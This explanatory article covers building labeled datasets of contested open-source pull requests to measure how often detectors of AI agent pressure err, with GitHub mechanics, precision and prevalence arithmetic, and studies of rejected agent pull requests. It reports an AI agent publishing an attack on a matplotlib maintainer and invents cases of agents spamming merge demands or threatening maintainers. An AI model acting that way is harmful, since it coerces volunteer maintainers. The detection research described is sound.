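# Building labeled datasets of disputed open-source contributions to measure how often detectors of AI agent pressure are wrong

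## What has to be labeled, and which two errors are being measured?

A labeled dataset of disputed open-source contributions is a collection of public arguments about rejected code. For each argument, people have recorded whether the rejection was right and whether what the contributor did next was manipulative or coercive. Researchers use the dataset to test detectors, which are classifiers that score contributors' replies for pressure and flag those above some threshold. A detector can make two errors, flagging a contributor who was merely disagreeing or missing a campaign to wear a volunteer down. Measuring how often each error happens requires trustworthy labels.

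Anyone may read, copy and change the source code of open-source software. A small group of maintainers, many of them unpaid, typically runs each project and decides whether to accept changes that others propose. They usually do this in public, so researchers can collect the arguments over these decisions.

### The life of a pull request

A proposed change reaches the maintainers as a pull request. GitHub, the largest host of such projects, defines this in *About pull requests* as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The contributor edits a copy of the code and submits the difference with a description. The pull request's page shows the discussion in chronological order, the individual commits (saved steps of the change), automated test results, and a comparison of the old and new files. Contributors can also open a pull request as a draft, which nobody can merge until it leaves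 draft status.

The next step is review, which, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, is open to anyone with read access to the repository, the project's stored code and history. A reviewer can leave general feedback without a verdict, approve the change, or request changes that the author should make before merging. None of these decides whether the change is merged. In a public project, someone with no authority can submit a harshly critical review, and a maintainer can request changes three times and then merge. A pull request counts as rejected when a maintainer closes it without merging it. Contributors can also close their own pull requests, which counts as withdrawal, so whoever builds the dataset has to check who closed each one.

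GitHub's *Closing a pull request* mentions unnecessary changes and alternative solutions in other branches as reasons for closing one, but doesn't mention bad code. A closed pull request might be broken, late, redundant or unwanted.

After a pull request is closed, the contributor can keep commenting unless a maintainer locks the thread. The contributor can also resubmit the same change under a new number, appeal to a different maintainer, or complain elsewhere. Any such action meant to change the decision is a follow-up, and the discussion becomes a contested thread once someone disputes the rejection. The maintainers may hold their position, or they may reverse it. A reversal can mean reopening the pull request and merging it, or later accepting its substance in someone else's pull request.

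GitHub records most of this. Its *Issue event types* page lists the kinds of events it stores, and each closing, comment, lock or cross-reference from another thread comes with the account responsible and the time. Comments also carry the commenter's standing in the project and the time of any later edit, which matters because the maintainer may have read an earlier version. A researcher can therefore reconstruct who closed what, who answered, and in what order. These records don't cover the follow-ups that happen elsewhere on the internet. For example, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, describes how an AI agent responded to a closed pull request by publishing an attack on him.

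### How AI agents came into these disputes

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a repository, edit files, run tests and open a pull request with little or no human help. Agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. A Japanese account of the same GitHub data, @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, puts the September number at 110 million. It also reports that 90% of agent-started pull requests merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest.

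So most agent contributions cause no dispute. Still, a tenth of the 110 million pull requests from a single month, or 11 million, did not merge within two weeks. This is far from a count of disputes, because some of them will merge later and the figures cover far more than open-source projects with outside contributors. But even a very small contested fraction would be a lot of threads.

Maintainers are under strain because contributions can take much less effort to produce than to review. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the AI rules of 67 prominent open-source projects and found that maintainers consistently describe review as the bottleneck, since AI makes pull requests easier to generate but not easier to check. AI has also made replies easier to generate. The programmer de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates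 that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal emulator library involve AI. He is mostly grateful for them, but he also describes contributors who paste a maintainer's objections into a chatbot and post whatever comes back, and he thinks that even an occasional encounter like this does damage. The contributor in a contested thread may thus be a person, a person relaying a model's text, or an agent acting alone, and a maintainer can spend an evening dealing with a reply that a model produced in seconds.

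### Two questions about every contested thread

The rejection label records whether the maintainers were right to turn the contribution down, wrong to do so, or impossible to judge either way. The pressure label records whether a follow-up was manipulative or coercive pressure rather than legitimate disagreement. Each rejection gets one rejection label, but each follow-up needs its own pressure label, because a contributor may begin with a fair question and end with a threat.

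Neither label determines the other. Excluding rejections that are impossible to judge, the labels can combine in four ways, and it is easy to invent a case for each.

| | Follow-up was legitimate | Follow-up was pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejection was right** | A contributor whose patch duplicates an existing function asks whether that function handles empty files, and drops the matter on learning that it does. | An agent whose patch breaks the build posts the same demand for a merge in thirty unrelated threads. |
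| **Rejection was wrong** | A maintainer closes a fix as unnecessary, and the contributor replies with a short test that crashes the program without it. | A contributor whose fix really does cure the crash threatens to complain to the maintainer's employer unless she merges it. |

People can behave well or badly whether or not they are right about the code. Asking annotators about the behavior and the code separately helps keep one judgment from influencing the other. An annotator who knows that the fix worked will be somewhat tempted to excuse the threat, and one who has just read the threat may think worse of the fix.

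Even so, the labels may well correlate in real threads. Contributors with a legitimate grievance may get angrier, or those with poor code may have little to offer besides pressure. Researchers couldn't tell which from a dataset with a single label for "bad thread".

The rejection label is difficult to assign partly because whether a rejection was right depends on more than whether the code works. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience. They distinguish correctness from reviewability, which is whether a pull request comes with enough context, evidence, scope control and accountable human engagement for reviewers to spend effort on it productively. A correct change can therefore still fall short on reviewability. Project rules also matter. Yang and colleagues class 14 of their 67 projects as prohibitionist, meaning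 that these projects seek to keep certain AI-generated input out of review altogether.

de Icaza ran into a rule about AI use at Godot, an open-source game engine. He submitted a small bug fix that his team had already tested in production, disclosed how he had used AI, and saw the project reject it under its guidelines. By his account, then, the maintainers followed their policy and the project went without a working fix. Two careful annotators could label that rejection differently unless their instructions state whether breach of a rule is a sufficient reason.

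Whether a pull request was merged or rejected cannot serve as its label. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) draws on a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests and concludes that outcomes alone are insufficient to assess an agent's performance, because some rejections stem from a project's workflow and others have no documented reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that the most common pattern among unmerged agent pull requests was abandonment by reviewers, with little or no human engagement before closing, so an unexplained closing is weak evidence about the code.

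### The two errors

The error rates themselves depend only on the pressure label. A false positive is a legitimate follow-up that the detector flags as pressure. A false negative is a follow-up that was pressure and that the detector does not flag. Four ratios describe how the detector does, and each has its own denominator:

- False positive rate = false positives ÷ all legitimate follow-ups
- False negative rate = false negatives ÷ all follow-ups that were pressure
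- Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags
- Prevalence = follow-ups that were pressure ÷ all follow-ups

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset holds 10,000 follow-ups and that 200 of them are pressure, a prevalence of 2%. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20% catches 160 of the 200 and misses 40. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 legitimate follow-ups.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
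|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Precision is 160 ÷ 650, or about 25%, so about three in four flags are on people who did nothing wrong. False flags outnumber correct ones, even with a 5% false positive rate and an 80% detection rate, because far more people are innocent than guilty.

Writing *p* for prevalence, *a* for the false positive rate and *b* for the false negative rate, the general relation is:

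precision = *p*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

If prevalence were 20%, the same detector would produce 1,600 correct flags and 400 wrong ones, and its precision would rise to 80%. At the original 2%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6% for half the flags to be correct, assuming the detector still caught the same share of real pressure.

Medicine has long faced the same problem with tests for rare conditions. Medical writers use the terms sensitivity (one minus the false negative rate), specificity (one minus the false positive rate) and positive predictive value (precision). *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A positive result is correct 82% of the time when half the population has the condition, but only 19% of the time when 5% has it.

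*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats predictive values as dependent on prevalence, and sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, although study design and population can shift them somewhat. Researchers can therefore add extra cases of pressure to a dataset of contested threads, so that they have enough to study, and still get usable error rates. Precision computed on the same data will overstate the detector's precision in real projects, where pressure is rarer. The error rates also carry over to a real project only if the follow-ups there resemble those in the dataset.

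Accuracy, the share of all follow-ups that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading when pressure is rare. The detector in the example catches four-fifths of the pressure and has an accuracy of (160 + 9,310) ÷ 10,000, or 94.7%. A detector that never flags anything would catch none of the pressure but have an accuracy of 98%, because 9,800 of the 10,000 follow-ups are legitimate. Google's machine learning course advises against using accuracy on imbalanced datasets, and a dataset with 2% prevalence is badly imbalanced.

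### What the rejection label adds

Even if the error rates depend only on the pressure label, it is still worth deciding whether the rejections were right, because some of the 490 false positives do more harm than others.

If maintainers stop reading a thread once the detector flags it, the harm from a false positive depends on whether the rejection was right. If it was right, the contributor's fair question goes unanswered, but the project's code is no worse. The contributor may still be discouraged. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work by Steinmacher and colleagues in which about 30% of surveyed contributors with unaccepted pull requests said that the experience had demotivated them or discouraged further contribution, and an undeserved flag for bullying would probably discourage them further. If the rejection was wrong, the follow-up was also a chance for maintainers to discover their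 mistake, so a false positive can lose valid work and leave users with the bug.

An overall false positive rate can hide how the flags divide between these cases. Suppose that 980 of the 9,800 legitimate follow-ups contest a wrong rejection. If the detector flags 5% of them and 5% of the rest, 49 of the 490 false positives put valid work at risk. But the two rates may differ, because contributors with a good case may argue longer and more insistently, which a crude detector would probably flag. If it flags 15% of the follow-ups that contest a wrong rejection and 3.9% of the others, the counts become 147 and 343. The overall rate is still 5%, but three times as many valid contributions are at risk.

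The rejection label also matters for false negatives, though less. Missed pressure may get bad code merged if the rejection was right, or good code merged if it was wrong, though by a method that nobody should want to reward. The maintainer bears the strain in either case, and choosing a threshold involves weighing that strain against lost contributions. Even a correct flag doesn't show whether the code is good. The contributor in the table who threatened to write to the maintainer's employer had still found a real crash that somebody ought to fix.

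## What does a closed contribution reveal about whether the rejection was right?

A pull request's closure can't serve as its rejection label, because maintainers close pull requests for many reasons and often don't state them. Calling a rejection right can also mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "right"

A rejection is consistent with the rules if the contribution broke a rule the project had published. It is technically sound if the code was defective or would have made the program worse. It is reasonable if the maintainer decided sensibly given the information available at the time. Later events support it if the project turns out no worse off without the change.

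Suppose an agent sends an image library a three-line fix for a crash, with a sample file attached. The maintainer can't reproduce the crash with that file on her own computer, so she closes the pull request. The crash is real, but it happens only on ARM processors, which the description doesn't mention. Under the library's contribution guide, maintainers will also close any fix without an automated test, and this one has none. Two months later the project replaces all its file-reading code, which eliminates the crash.

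| Meaning | Verdict on this rejection | A change of detail that would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the rules | Right: the fix had no automated test | The project adopted the testing rule a month after the closing |
| Technically sound | Wrong: the fix cures a real crash | The fix only hides the crash by showing a blank image |
| Reasonable at the time | Right: she tried the file and had no hint about processors | The description named the processor |
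| Borne out later | Right: the project soon had no use for the fix | The project kept the old code, and users kept reporting the crash |

Each change of detail reverses only one of the four verdicts. Two annotators could therefore agree on every fact of this case and still give opposite answers to "was the rejection right?" Recording the four answers separately avoids this. Anyone who needs a single verdict can combine them later, but the four answers can't be recovered from a single verdict. By de Icaza's account, for instance, the rejection of his fix for Godot was right in the first sense and wrong in the second.

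Annotators have to judge a closed contribution by the rules in force on the day it was closed. Hora (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, identified 281 AI contribution policies and tracked 92 dedicated policy files over time, half of which had changed since their creation. Annotators also need to separate whether a rule existed from whether it was a good rule. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, borrow a distinction from the philosophy of law in their study of AI policies. Legal positivists hold that a law is valid because the competent authority enacted it by the proper procedure, while natural lawyers hold that it must also be just. The positivist view suits this part of the label because an annotator can look up a ban on AI in minutes but could argue indefinitely about whether it was fair.

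### What closings turn out to mean

Some closed pull requests were never rejected. In *Merging pull requests instead of closing them*, a discussion among PHP's developers, one participant explains that maintainers often amend a change slightly before merging it. GitHub then doesn't recognize the merge and shows the pull request as closed. Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues (2018) ran into the same problem in *Almost There*, when they surveyed 335 people whose contributions had apparently all failed. Forty-four of them (13.1%) replied that this was a mistake, and some pointed to projects, such as Django, that have their own merging procedures. About a third of the respondents (32.4%) disagreed with the decision on their pull request, so such disagreement is common, whether or not it is usually justified.

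In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta and colleagues tested how much a genuine rejection reveals. They started with AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents, and kept closed ones that had at least one human comment and came from repositories with at least 500 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. This left 9,799, from which they sampled 717, including 353 rejections. Two annotators independently coded each one and marked ambiguous cases "unknown". Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

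Only 126 of the 353 rejections (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) had workflow causes, for example that someone else had already made the change, the pull request had gone stale, or its author had only been testing something. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible rationale. Even if the agent had failed in all 117, treating every closing as proof of bad code would be wrong 31.2% of the time.

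Treating every rejection as a sign of faulty work is more wrong for some contributors than for others. Peralta and colleagues found clear failures in 47.8% of the rejected pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but in only 24.2% of those from another agent, Devin, whose pull requests were more often rejected for workflow reasons.

These categories don't translate directly into labels for whether a rejection was right, because the annotators were asking whether the agent had failed. A maintainer is right to close a duplicate even if the code is flawless. Even when two annotators agree that a maintainer complained about a bug, the bug may not have existed.

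### Contributions that maintainers called slop

One might expect harsher rejections to come with better reasons. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) collected pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", a slang term for low-value generated content. Maintainers often do this by renaming the pull request or attaching a label, so the researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for titles and labels containing "slop" or similar terms, such as "ai spam". They found 1,959 matches. One researcher read the matches and discarded 173, for example because "slop" meant something else in that project, which left 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories.

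The search thus had a precision of 91.17%, but this figure doesn't show whether the maintainers were fair to call these contributions slop. The researchers also couldn't estimate how many such pull requests they missed, because the search couldn't find those that maintainers closed without using any of these words.

Raskin and colleagues then coded the reasons maintainers had posted, allowing several per pull request. Maintainers cited an incorrect fix 64 times, a failure to build 42 times, and a breach of the project's AI policy 141 times. In 117 cases their only reason amounted to "looks AI to me". They gave no reason in 439 cases, about a quarter of the 1,779 pull requests still online at the time of coding, although Raskin and colleagues describe unexplained cases as the majority.

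Two projects, the machine-learning library transformers and the command-line toolkit click, account for 745 of the 1,786 pull requests and 339 of the 439 closed without explanation. In the other projects, only about 10% are unexplained. The researchers suggest that maintainers stop giving reasons when they are tired, but say they may also have a deliberate policy of not replying or discuss the pull requests in private channels.

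Even when maintainers state their reasons, Raskin and colleagues warn that these are rationalizations after the fact, and that maintainers may prefer respectable reasons to intuitive ones. If so, more than 117 of these rejections were based on appearance. The collection also can't serve as a set of contested threads as it stands, since only 4.1% of the contributors protested.

### Rejections for breaking a policy or looking like AI

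A rejection on policy grounds shows, at most, that the contribution broke a rule. Among the projects in Raskin and colleagues' data, click bans generative AI, while another allows it but wants a human to write the description. A perfect patch could break either rule. According to Robles and German, AI policies are meant to protect maintainers' attention, keep somebody accountable, sustain real conversation during review, preserve ways for newcomers to learn, and address legal and quality concerns. Most of these aims have nothing to do with whether a patch works. The legal ones are a partial exception, because a project may be unable to use working code if it can't establish where the code came from.

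"Looks AI to me" is weaker because it is a guess about where the code came from. It could justify a rejection by itself only if the guess is correct and the project forbids AI. Few projects forbid it. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories in which 118 had an AI policy and 78% of those policies permitted AI-assisted contributions, leaving about 26 repositories whose policies did not permit them.

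A maintainer who suspects AI use may still have noticed something wrong with the code, but the suspicion could also bias her judgment of it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The effect came mainly from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

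Butler and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned descriptions of the author. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect, but a junior job title lowered the ratings of both the code and its author. Nearly all the participants (97.8%) used AI to write code, so I wouldn't expect the finding about disclosure to hold for a volunteer who has recently closed dozens of low-quality AI-generated pull requests. Because the author's description can change how reviewers rate identical code, a maintainer's low opinion of a patch is weaker evidence against it than a failing test, especially when she also complains about where the patch came from.

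### How many rejections go unexplained?

Estimates of this share range from 4% to 68%, even though the studies below all drew on AIDev. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest estimate, using categories from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which had put the share at 64.1%. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) extended the same categories for security work. Two more studies looked only at bug fixes: *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) and *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026).

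| Study | Rejections examined | Unexplained | What counted as unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654, by five agents and humans | 67.9% | No feedback in the review discussion |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes, Codex excluded | 49.3% | No clear reason in comments, test results or outside material |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 219 related to security | 38.8% | No explanation or comment from a reviewer |
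| *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | 600, by five agents | 38% | No meaningful human interaction |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 with human comments | 33.1% | No reliable signal in comments, test results or closing context |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes, by five agents | 4.0% | No rationale after also reading code, commit history and linked issues |

The two bug-fix studies make the most instructive comparison. Codex doesn't explain the gap between them, because Alam and colleagues' share would still be only 5.5% (13 of 235) without it. Alam and colleagues followed linked issues to see whether another pull request had solved the problem, and attributed 22.1% of the rejections to this. Abujadallah and colleagues put only 5.9% in their nearest category. Agreement on the judgments was also lower in their study, with a kappa of 0.605 against Alam and colleagues' 0.82.

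Where annotators look matters just as much for Codex. Nakashima and colleagues read only the discussions and found no explanation for 82.6% of rejected Codex pull requests. Alam and colleagues attributed 50 of 91 rejected Codex fixes to failing tests and classed none as closed without a rationale. GitHub displays test results separately from the conversation, so someone reading only the conversation can easily miss them. But Alam and colleagues' attributions may also be wrong, because a failing test shows a problem with the change or the test, and the maintainer may have closed the pull request for another reason.

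The share of unexplained pull requests also depends on how the categories are defined. Alam and colleagues use three separate categories for pull requests that nobody reviewed, that were only partially reviewed, or that automation closed for inactivity. Counting these as unexplained too would raise the share from 4.0% to 23.3%.

Definitions probably explain less of the gap between 67.9% and 38.8%, because Nakashima's and Rabbi's teams used closely related categories and both counted inactivity separately, but their samples were very different. Among Codex's rejected pull requests alone, 56.2% were unexplained in the security-related sample, against 82.6% in the general sample. Maintainers may explain rejections more often when security is at stake. They often seem to give humans no explanation either, since Nakashima and colleagues found none for 62.4% of the rejected pull requests by humans.

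So the share of unexplained cases depends heavily on how thoroughly annotators search. Alam and colleagues spent about 100 person-hours on their 326 cases, or 18 minutes each. Anyone building a dataset should plan for a similar amount of time and list the evidence annotators must check before labeling a thread unexplained.

### Four values for the rejection label

I would give the rejection label four values, based on the facts at the time the contribution was closed. A plain right or wrong is too coarse, and tracking all four meanings of "right" is too much for everyday use.

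| Value | What annotators have to find | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the stated ground | The maintainer gave a reason that was true and sufficient | She links to an earlier pull request that makes the same change |
| Right on another ground | Her reason was missing, false or insufficient, but a sufficient one existed | She writes "looks AI to me" in a project that allows AI, and the patch breaks the build |
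| Wrong | The code worked, the project had a use for it, and no sufficient ground existed | She writes the same about a patch that fixes a confirmed bug and follows every rule |
| Undeterminable | The surviving record does not settle the matter | She silently closes a patch for hardware that no annotator can obtain |

Under this scheme, the maintainer of the image library was right on another ground, because her stated reason was mistaken but the fix lacked the required test. If the project had no testing rule, her rejection would have been wrong, though still reasonable. Reasonableness and later events, including any reversal, go into separate fields and don't decide the label.

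The first two values both count as right, but keeping them separate helps annotators interpret the agent's follow-up. If the agent replies that the crash occurs only on ARM processors, it is correcting a real mistake, even though the maintainer can still refuse the fix for lack of a test. An annotator who saw only "right" might mistake the reply for stubbornness.

Annotators will disagree about which grounds are sufficient for rejection, because almost any pull request breaks some rule, and an annotator who looks for another ground will usually find one. I would accept a breach as sufficient only if the project's rules list rejection as a consequence or its maintainers have closed other contributions for the same thing. In Robles and German's data, some AI policies list rejection or a ban as a possible consequence, and others list none.

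Maintainers decide what their project is for, so a matter of taste such as "we don't want this feature" should normally be sufficient grounds for rejection, unless the project had publicly asked for the feature and had not withdrawn the request.

### Keeping or dropping undeterminable threads

Unexplained rejections could reasonably be dropped. Peralta and colleagues recommend treating them separately or excluding them from evaluations based on precision, because they add noise. Nakashima and colleagues point out that they also leave a smaller sample for studying the reasons for rejection, and offer simple filters to remove them. One discards pull requests closed by their submitters within seven days. Another discards those closed within 45 days by somebody who left no comment. These filters are crude. Their average precision across the two classes is 69% and 73%, so they would also discard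 a fair number of rejections that do have an explanation.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting patients with ambiguous test results separately rather than excluding them, since exclusion can leave only the clear-cut extremes and make a test look better than it is. This advice applies only partly here, because it mainly concerns ambiguity in the test under study, whereas here the reference label is in doubt. But the same guidance also allows for an ambiguous reference by adding another category to the table.

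For a dataset about pressure, I think there is a stronger case for keeping threads where we can't determine whether the rejection was right. Neither label determines the other, so these threads can still have a usable pressure label. They may also be unusually hard for a detector, because a contributor who got no explanation has a good reason to ask for one, perhaps several times, and could look like they are pestering the maintainer.

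Suppose that 400 of 1,000 legitimate follow-ups respond to rejections that can't be determined to be right or wrong, and that the detector flags 10% of those 400 and 4% of the other 600. Its false positive rate is 6.4%, but if the researchers drop the 400, they will report 4%.

Recording why a thread is undeterminable also helps. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* distinguishes missing results, invalid results, and valid results that leave the probability of disease unchanged. The nearest equivalents here are a deleted thread, a thread closed without comment and with no other evidence, and a full record with evenly balanced evidence. More work might settle the last case, but it is unlikely to recover a deleted thread.

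Some calculations need the rejection label, such as the share of false positives that put valid work at risk. These results should be reported as a range when some rejections can't be judged right or wrong. If 20 of 100 false positives followed wrong rejections, 50 followed right ones and 30 followed rejections that can't be judged either way, the share is between 20% and 50%. Leaving out the 30 would give about 29%, which is correct only if those rejections were wrong about as often as the rest.

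## Can reopened and later-merged contributions show which rejections were wrong?

Reopened and later-merged contributions can sometimes show which rejections were wrong. Maintainers who accept a contribution they had rejected may be correcting a mistake, and few outsiders know the project as well as they do. But they may also be responding to better code, undoing an accidental click, or giving in to someone who kept pressuring them. The rejection label is based on the facts at the time of closing, so a reversal is useful evidence only when it reveals something that was already true then.

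### Collecting closings, reopenings and merges

Researchers first need the full sequence of events for each pull request, because its final state can hide a rejection. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), for example, classifies an agent's pull request as merged if GitHub has a merge time for it, and as closed without merging if there is only a closing time. This works for counting merged changes, but a pull request that a maintainer rejected, reopened and then merged is counted only as merged.

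The full sequence can be downloaded in bulk, as Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2021) did in *On Wasted Contributions* for 435,048 pull requests from ten large projects. For each closing, the researcher should save who closed the pull request, when, and which version of the code it contained. The dataset should exclude withdrawals and closings by bots, since a maintainer who reopens either is not changing her mind. Alam and colleagues found that automation had closed 30 of their 326 unmerged bug fixes (9.2%) for inactivity.

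### Finding merges that GitHub shows as closings

Some of the remaining closings will be merges that GitHub didn't recognize, like those that PHP's developers described. Gousios and Zaidman (2014), in *A Dataset for Pull Request Research*, looked for such cases among 336,502 pull requests from 865 projects. They counted a pull request as merged if it passed any of four tests, applied in this order:

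1. At least one of its commits appears in the project's main branch.
2. A commit in the main branch closes the pull request with a phrase such as "fixes #123".
3. One of the last three comments identifies a commit in the main branch and contains a word such as "merged" or "applied".
4. The last comment before the closing contains such a word.

GitHub listed 60% of the pull requests as merged. The tests identified another 24%, which left 16% unmerged. So 24 of every 40 pull requests that looked rejected had apparently been merged. Gousios and Zaidman warn that the tests miss some merges and wrongly detect others, and that the fourth test is especially prone to false positives. It would count a pull request as merged if a maintainer wrote "I would have merged this if it had tests", and it accounts for a quarter of the merges that the tests found.

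A dataset that relies on GitHub's merge times can label accepted contributions as rejected. Nadri, Rodríguez-Pérez and Nagappan (2021), in *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity*, explain that GitHub records no merge time for cherry-picked pull requests, whose commits a maintainer has copied over individually. Their study of 2.5 million pull requests therefore counts these as not merged.

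The first test depends on commit identifiers, which change when a maintainer squashes several commits into one or rebases them (reapplies them on top of newer code). According to *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026), the share of active public projects with at least one squash-merged pull request rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025. GitHub's standard title for a squashed commit ends with the pull request number, which researchers can search for. *PR-SZZ* (2022), a method for tracing bugs back to the changes that caused them, also compares commit messages.

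Some projects need their own rules for telling accepted pull requests from rejected ones. *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* (Legay, Decan and Mens, 2018) describes two. Homebrew-core, the main package collection for the software installer Homebrew, closes most pull requests without merging them and integrates the ones it wants by other means, such as maintainers committing the changes themselves. The web framework Angular automatically integrates pull requests that carry certain labels, but GitHub then shows them as rejected. Researchers can recover the outcome from Angular's labels, but homebrew-core has no equivalent. A researcher who overlooks such a policy will see a rejection followed by the same code appearing in the project, and could mistake this for a reversal.

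### Linking a rejected change to later ones

A rejected change can also be accepted later under a different number if the contributor resubmits it, someone else submits the same idea, or a maintainer writes her own version.

The cross-references that GitHub records are the easiest links to collect. In *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) found references to only 1,412 of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents (4.2%). They had to read a sample of 213 references to learn each one's purpose. Nearly half of the sampled references by humans (48%) added to the earlier work or updated it, and 30% fixed it. A reference therefore gives the researcher a pair to examine, and many pairs will have no reference.

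Bug reports are another way to find these connections. For example, Alam and colleagues followed linked issues from "Fix JsonValue serialization InvalidCastException in Orleans JsonCodec" to "Improve support for serializing System.Text.Json types", a connection that comparing titles could easily miss.

A later merge by the same contributor is weak evidence that the merged pull request is linked to the rejected one. In the three large projects that Legay and colleagues studied, contributors submitted another pull request after 69% to 88% of rejections, and many of these new pull requests were presumably about something else. Researchers should also require a shared issue or similar changes to the same files. To check candidate links in a large dataset, they could adapt the method of *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which searches for later fixes to merged agent pull requests and verifies the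 candidates with human validation and a language model whose judgments align with human ones.

When a maintainer merges a duplicate of a patch she closed, the dates help show whether she reversed a rejection. If she closes a patch as unwanted in March and merges a stranger's equivalent in June, she has changed her decision. Closing a patch because an earlier pull request does the same thing, and then merging the earlier one, is not a reversal. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Redundancy, Context, and Preference*, studied duplicates in 26 projects, and cite earlier work that put complete or partial duplication at 3.4% on average and 51% in the worst-affected project.

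Abandoned contributions can look like wrongly rejected ones. When a contributor stops replying, somebody else may finish the work and get it merged, although the maintainers never rejected it. Khatoonabadi and colleagues looked for abandoned contributions by searching comments for words such as "stale" and "no response", and found 4,450. They checked 100 by hand, and seven were rejections whose discussion contained one of the words. It is therefore safer to read the threads such a search finds than to delete them automatically.

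### Comparing the code and waiting long enough

Once two changes are linked, the researcher compares the version that the maintainers rejected with the one they accepted. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how this comparison can credit the contributor with other people's work. Seeing what a merge added requires the state of the project just before it, but the starting point that GitHub stores can be older if other work has gone in since. For ordinary and squashed merges, the right starting point is the first parent of the commit that the merge produced.

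Each merged version should be classified as unchanged from the rejected one, adjusted only to fit newer code, or revised in substance. The size of the difference is a poor guide, because a single added line may be exactly what the maintainer had asked for. Somebody has to read the differences alongside the maintainer's objections.

Every rejection also needs the same minimum time in which it could be reversed. Otherwise last month's rejections will look sounder than those from two years ago merely because nobody has had time to revisit them. Khatoonabadi and colleagues waited for six months without activity by the contributor before treating a pull request as abandoned, which seems a reasonable minimum here too. A year would be safer for projects that release new versions rarely. If the limit is a year, researchers should include only rejections that are at least a year old and calculate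 the rate using only reversals within the first year, though they can still record later ones.

### How often maintainers reopen what they closed

Three studies by overlapping teams used the same 100,622 pull requests from seven popular projects, so they count as one measurement of how common reopening is. *Predicting Which Pull Requests Will Get Reopened in GitHub* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents a program that predicts reopenings within a project. *What are the Characteristics of Reopened Pull Requests?* (Jiang, Mohamed and Zhang, 2019) investigates the reasons for reopening. *Cross-project Reopened Pull Request Prediction in GitHub* (Mohamed, Zhang and Jiang, 2020) tests whether a predictor trained on one project works on another. The counts in the 2020 paper add up to 1,703 reopened pull requests, or 1.7%. The share ranged from 0.8% in the game framework cocos2d-x to 3.8%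 in Zend Framework, a collection of PHP packages.

*Multi-Output Learning for Predicting Evaluation and Reopening of GitHub Pull Requests* (Banyongrakkul, 2022) covers 143,886 closed pull requests submitted to 54 projects between August 2010 and August 2022. Of these, 2,387 (1.7%) had been reopened at least once, the same overall rate as in the earlier count.

Both figures are shares of all pull requests, not of rejections. In Banyongrakkul's data, 44,470 pull requests ended up rejected, so even if every reopening had followed a rejection, maintainers would have reopened only about one rejection in twenty. The data also predate the recent surge in agent contributions, and maintainers who face far more pull requests may have less time to reconsider rejections.

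Jiang and colleagues found that people reopened pull requests because of bugs, changed minds, missing or failing tests, and incompatible versions, among other reasons. Most of these reasons involve unfinished work rather than errors of judgment. Reopened pull requests also had a lower acceptance rate, more comments, and longer reviews than others. Reopening alone therefore doesn't show that a rejection was reversed, so the researcher has to check whether a merge followed.

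Maintainers sometimes reconsider a rejection, and Banyongrakkul describes a case from the programming language Ruby. In November 2019 a contributor proposed a fix for an error in loading files. A maintainer closed it because it seemed unrelated to Ruby, then decided that parts of it were relevant and reopened it. A second maintainer reviewed and accepted it. This is promising evidence of a wrong rejection because the first maintainer withdrew his reason for it. Before relying on this evidence, an annotator would still compare the two versions of the code and read what the contributor wrote in between.

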